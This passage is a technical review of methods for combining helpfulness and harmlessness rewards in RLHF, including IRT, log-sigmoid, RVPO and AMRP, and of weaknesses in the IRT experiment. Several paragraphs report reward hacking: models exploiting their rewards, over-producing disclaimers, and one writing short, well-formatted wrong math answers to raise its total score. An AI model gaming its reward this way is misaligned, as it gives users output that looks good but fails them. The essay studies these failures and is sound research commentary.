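If the constant had a systematic effect, the harmlessness win rate would probably show some trend, but it shows none. As the constant rises from −5 to 10, the win rate goes from 0.67 to 0.47, 0.75, 0.47 and 0.66. Whether luck or the constant raised it to 0.75, the result is a problem for IRT, because changing the constant doesn't change how the reward ranks responses.

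Two further runs suggest that chance strongly affected the results. With γ = 0 and τ = −10, β affects only responses with harmlessness scores below −10. Such scores should be rare unless typical scores were far from zero, since a 10-point gap between two responses corresponds to odds of 22,000 to 1 that the higher-scoring one is preferred. If they were rare, the three values of β should give nearly the same model. But the win rates were 0.66 for harmlessness and 0.51 for helpfulness with β = 1, 0.81 and 0.35 with β = 2, and 0.53 and 0.65 with β = 3.

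The tables also include two entries with β = 1, γ = 0 and τ = 0, which is exactly the plain sum. These entries probably compare the plain-sum model with itself or with a near-copy, because 96% to 100% of their comparisons were ties, and independently trained models would differ much more.

Maura Rivero acknowledges in his thesis that the team trained only one model per setting, for lack of computing resources, and that the results are "not very stable". The workshop version, published nine months later, omits this warning. Choosing the best of 24 single runs makes the problem worse, because it favors lucky runs. Testing the winner on new prompts doesn't correct for this, because the model still comes from the same run. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning settings on several random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a run, and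 then testing the best settings on new seeds. Repeating runs is feasible at this scale, since *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) used a reward model of similar size and reports four runs for each configuration.

### Missing comparisons

The only judge in the experiment was an autorater, Gemma 2 27B. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 other language models as judges of safety. Swapping the order of the two responses moved one judge's win rates by 29 percentage points and those of six others by 12 to 23 points. Maura-Rivero and colleagues do not report swapping or randomizing the order. Most of the judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study also favored responses that began with an apology, even when the rest was unchanged. If Gemma has a similar bias toward disclaimers, it probably favored the plain-sum model, and the IRT model's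 real advantage in harmlessness could be larger than the win rate indicates.

The researchers trained only 2-billion-parameter models. They expect the method to work at larger sizes but list this as an open question. They define Full IRT but report no runs that used it. They also did not compare IRT with rival methods, including the transformation Nagpal had helped develop a year earlier.

The most useful missing comparison is with a weighted sum. The plain sum gave both scores a weight of 1, whereas IRT's setting was chosen from a search over 24. A fair test would have included a search over weights too, since counting harmlessness double also separates harmful responses from acceptable ones. The nearest run in the appendix used γ = 0, β = 2 and τ = 5, which amounts to a double weight on harmlessness if few scores exceeded 5. Its win rates were 0.54 on harmlessness and 0.21 on helpfulness,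 much worse than the chosen setting. With β = 3, close to a triple weight, the helpfulness win rate rose to 0.57 and the harmlessness win rate fell to 0.40. A heavier weight on harmlessness should not make a model more helpful and more harmful, so these single runs are weak evidence of how well a tuned weighted sum would do.

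## Other ways to stop a good score hiding a bad one

No outside team appears to have published a test of IRT. Several teams have tested the broader idea that a low score should count more than a high one, and some used the repeated runs and tuned baselines that the IRT experiment lacked.

### Two earlier curves

IRT's direct predecessor is the log-sigmoid transformation of Wang and colleagues. It starts from a goal rather than a curve. A response counts as good if annotators would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, and training should make each response more likely in proportion to its chance of being good. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies a response's probability by exp(R/λ). With λ = 1, the reward therefore has to be the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. Under Bradley-Terry, that is

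u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary zero point.

When there are several qualities, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the total is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on every quality, assuming the judgments on different qualities are independent for a given response. With both references at zero, the harmful response A from the earlier tables has an 11% chance of being good on both qualities, the acceptable response B has a 39% chance, and the punting response C has a 24% chance.

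The transformation also handles the paper's examples better than a plain sum. A response that wins 90% of the time on both qualities scores above one that wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. With a KL weight of 0.2, the odds of the first response relative to the second rise by a factor of about 20, whereas the plain sum leaves them unchanged. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds by about 1.05, compared with about 100,000 under the plain sum.

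*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) used an even earlier curve that shares half of its formula with IRT. It turns a score r above zero into ln(r + 1), which is IRT's upper branch at the chosen settings, and a score of zero or less into 1 − e^(−r), so −2 becomes −6.4. This curve keeps getting steeper as scores fall, as the Inada conditions require, while IRT's does not. But Smith and colleagues took their inspiration from loss aversion, and neither version of the IRT paper cites them.

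The table gives the value of one more point at different scores, with each threshold or reference at zero.

| Curve | Score of −4 | Score of −1 | Just above 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| IRT (β = 2, γ = 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| IRT, halved | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Split log and exponential | 54.6 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

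The log-sigmoid is nearly straight for low scores and nearly flat for high ones. If a developer transforms every score, halving all the transformed scores has the same effect at the optimum as doubling the KL weight, so the fairest comparison is between the log-sigmoid and the halved IRT. They differ mainly just below the threshold, where the log-sigmoid bends smoothly, and at high scores, where it flattens faster. So Wang and colleagues had reached roughly the same shape a year earlier by a different argument, and their results are also evidence about IRT's shape.

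Smith and colleagues tested their curve in simulated grid worlds. Agents using it learned faster than agents using a method with a fixed safety threshold on three of four tasks, and performed equally well once trained. Smith and colleagues wanted a transformation to keep the sign of a score, so that an agent could compare an action with doing nothing, which scores zero. Zero has no such meaning in reward model scores.

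### Results with the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on the same Anthropic dataset as the IRT experiment, and also used only helpfulness prompts when they combined the two rewards. Their baseline was stronger because they tried nine weightings of the raw scores, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best. They also trained models at a range of KL weights. They scored the results with a larger reward model not used in training. A response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

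The log-sigmoid did better than the weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. Near the starting model, where reward hacking is rare, Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the log-sigmoid favoring balanced responses. Farther away, the weighted sum's performance decayed as the model exploited its rewards, and the gap became much larger. Training on raw harmlessness scores alone produced many responses that told the user to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, and the transformation made them much rarer. The disclaimers from the plain-sum model in the IRT experiment look similar.

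The log-sigmoid also outperformed the weighted sum when Wang and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They instead drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Random variation between reinforcement learning runs, the main worry about the IRT results, can't explain this advantage.

The definition of a win favors the method, though. A response must pass a threshold on both qualities to win, which is almost exactly what the log-sigmoid is designed to encourage. A response that is excellent on one quality and slightly below the median on the other counts as a failure, even if people would prefer it. The judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

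### One threshold or one per prompt

IRT uses one threshold for all prompts, while the log-sigmoid uses a separate reference for each prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call their choice "more principled and scalable", but they don't support this with an experiment or a detailed argument.

The case for scalability is reasonable. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues could use canned replies such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and trained two more models to predict the mean and spread of the scores. They used these predictions to estimate a high percentile, the 85th when training for helpfulness alone and the 75th when combining rewards. IRT needs only a single number, the threshold, but each candidate threshold in the search required training another language model.

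The claim that IRT is more principled is hard to defend. When Wang and colleagues replaced the per-prompt reference with a constant zero before applying the log-sigmoid, the model did worse than with raw scores. Centering the scores without the curve made no difference. They explain that a constant set too low makes the reward level off while responses are still poor, and one set too high gives the curve almost no effect. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it goes against using a single threshold of zero, but the test covered only helpfulness, whereas the main IRT experiment transformed harmlessness.

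### Apple's soft minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) avoid setting a threshold in *RVPO*, a paper from Apple. Their method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns from how they compare. GRPO adds up the rewards before comparing the responses. A variant, GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group (subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) and then averages the results.

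RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum. For M standardized scores Z₁ to Z_M, it computes

SoftMin = −(1/k) · ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M]

As k approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest score. With k = 1, scores of 2 and −2 combine to about −1.33, while two scores of 0 combine to 0. GDPO would give both pairs 0. In the uneven pair, the −2 has 98% of the marginal weight, so raising the higher score barely raises the combined score.

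At k = 1, SoftMin ranks responses in the same order as a sum of −e^(−Z), one of the curves that satisfy the Inada conditions. The outer logarithm returns the result to the original scale, so scores of −10 and 0 combine to about −9.3, whereas the sum alone would be about −22,000. RVPO can therefore penalize very low scores more and more heavily without letting one response dominate a batch, which is the problem IRT's straight lower branch was meant to prevent.

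Standardizing also cancels the arbitrary constant for each prompt, but it makes each score relative to the other responses to that prompt. If all the responses are dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a positive score for harmlessness.

### How well the soft minimum worked

For the main test, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical questions. Another language model checked each response against 5 to 17 criteria, which served as separate rewards. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds and tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. HealthBench's developers had checked its scoring against physicians' preferences. The table gives the mean score at each run's best checkpoint, followed by the score at the end of training.

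| Method | 3B best / final | 7B best / final | 14B best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holistic score | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| Average of standardized scores (GDPO) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Lowest standardized score only | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
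| RVPO | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

At 14B, RVPO's best checkpoints lead GDPO's by nearly three standard errors, estimated from the spread between seeds, but lead the single holistic score by just over one. The lead over GDPO shrinks to 0.022 at 7B and 0.002 at 3B. RVPO leads the weighted sum, the closest equivalent of the IRT baseline, by 0.022 at 14B and by 0.001 at both 7B and 3B.

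The final scores differ much more. Most methods lost a large part of their performance late in training, and RVPO generally lost less. Its final score was 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the weighted sum's at all three sizes. So the clearest benefit of favoring low scores here was less damage from long training. A developer who saves checkpoints and picks the best one would gain less from it.

GDPO may be a poor baseline for comparison. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give correct, short answers to math problems. GDPO averaged 13% accuracy, compared with 39% for a weighted sum of the raw rewards. Yuan and colleagues found the reverse in a different math setup, with 53% for GDPO and 38% for a plain sum.

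Montero and colleagues used single 7B runs to choose how k should change during training. The winning schedule ended at 0.204 in its single run but averaged 0.152 over five seeds. The chosen IRT setting also came from a search over single runs.

In one exploratory run, Montero and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving the criteria fixed priority weights after standardizing them. With these weights, GDPO finished at 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204 in the matching run.

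RVPO brought no clear gain in a task with two rewards, the same number as in the IRT experiment. Montero and colleagues trained models to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct formatting. The models learned the format faster with RVPO, but on a standard benchmark, RVPO and GDPO both scored 71.9% with 1.5-billion-parameter models. With 3-billion-parameter models, RVPO scored 80.4% and GDPO 80.7%, and scores varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

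Any method that gives extra weight to the lowest score also risks giving extra weight to an unreliable one, because noise can produce low scores too. Montero and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the judge's verdicts on one criterion half of the time, which left that criterion with no information. RVPO gave it 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and using only the lowest score gave it 2.10 times. HealthBench scores barely changed. But the errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn from them. The test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as those of a reward model that always overrates disclaimers.

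### Other formulas for the worst score

Maura Rivero lists several older ways to combine scores in his thesis, though he doesn't test them. The strictest is Chebyshev scalarization, which measures how far each score falls short of its floor and minimizes the largest shortfall, after any weighting. With floors at zero, response A has a shortfall of 2, B has none and C has a shortfall of 1. Only the largest shortfall matters, so two responses that meet every floor tie, even if one is far more helpful. The result also changes abruptly when a different score becomes the worst. A log-sum-exp formula, closely related to SoftMin, smooths those changes.

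Power means let a developer choose how much the worst score matters:

M_p = [(s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

The power mean of the scores 4 and 1 is 2.5 when p = 1 (the ordinary average), 2 as p approaches zero, 1.6 when p = −1, and 1 as p approaches minus infinity (the minimum). *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies power means to RLHF with several objectives.

Economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to describe how capital and labor combine to produce output. The function is a weighted power mean multiplied by a constant, and its main parameter sets how easily one input can replace another. The function becomes a weighted sum at one extreme of that parameter, and at the other the scarcest input alone limits output.

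These formulas are closely related to IRT. When all scores are above their thresholds, Full IRT ranks responses in the same order as a power mean of r − τ + 1 with p = 1 − γ. When γ = 1, this is the geometric mean (p = 0), which ranks responses by the product of their r − τ + 1 values.

IRT has an advantage over the thesis's power mean below the threshold. Power means need positive inputs, so Maura Rivero replaces every score below its floor with the same small positive number. A slightly rude response and a dangerous one are then treated as equally bad, whereas IRT is linear below the threshold and still gives them different values. RVPO avoids the problem differently. It amounts to the logarithm of a power mean of e^Z, and e^Z is always positive.

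### Weights that change during training

Constrained RLHF treats some scores as requirements rather than as parts of a total. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, in which training maximizes one main objective while the others must reach minimum levels. An algorithm typically enforces each minimum with a weight that rises while the score is too low and falls once the score meets the minimum, so a penalty factor like β doesn't have to be chosen by hand. But the minimum normally applies to the average score across responses, so many safe responses can still offset a few very harmful ones.

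Thresholds can also cap rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues in which training raises a reward only up to the level where further increases stop improving real quality. Finding that level requires a more trustworthy measure of quality, which Wang and colleagues consider a drawback.

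Yuan and colleagues give a clear example of a sum hiding a failure during training. They trained a model on math problems, rewarding it equally for correct answers, correct format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. By the end of training, its average accuracy on three benchmarks had fallen from 56% to 38%.

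The paper that introduces Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) compares equal weights with a rule that gives more weight to whichever quality has the lower average score. AMRP also accounts for whether a score is unstable or has stopped improving.

| Task | Equal weights | More weight on lower scores | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math accuracy, GRPO | 37.5 | 43.5 | 60.7 |
| Math accuracy, GDPO | 52.5 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
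| Math accuracy, proximal policy optimization | 54.3 | 55.7 | 57.8 |
| Answers with citations, Qwen3-4B | 51.0 | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| Answers with citations, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 66.1 | 75.6 |
| Open-ended questions, Qwen3-4B | 78.9 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 |

Favoring the lower score helped with citations. In math, the result depended on the training algorithm, and accuracy fell by almost 10 points with GDPO. AMRP did better in every row, so a low score alone doesn't seem to be enough to decide where training effort should go.

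The test on open-ended questions is the most similar to the IRT experiment, because a learned reward model scored the responses for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Favoring the lower score did slightly worse than equal weights in this test. Yuan and colleagues point out that these three qualities mostly improve together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more often, so a method like IRT might help more with them. Yuan and colleagues' rule also responds to a quality's average over many responses, whereas IRT penalizes each bad response individually.
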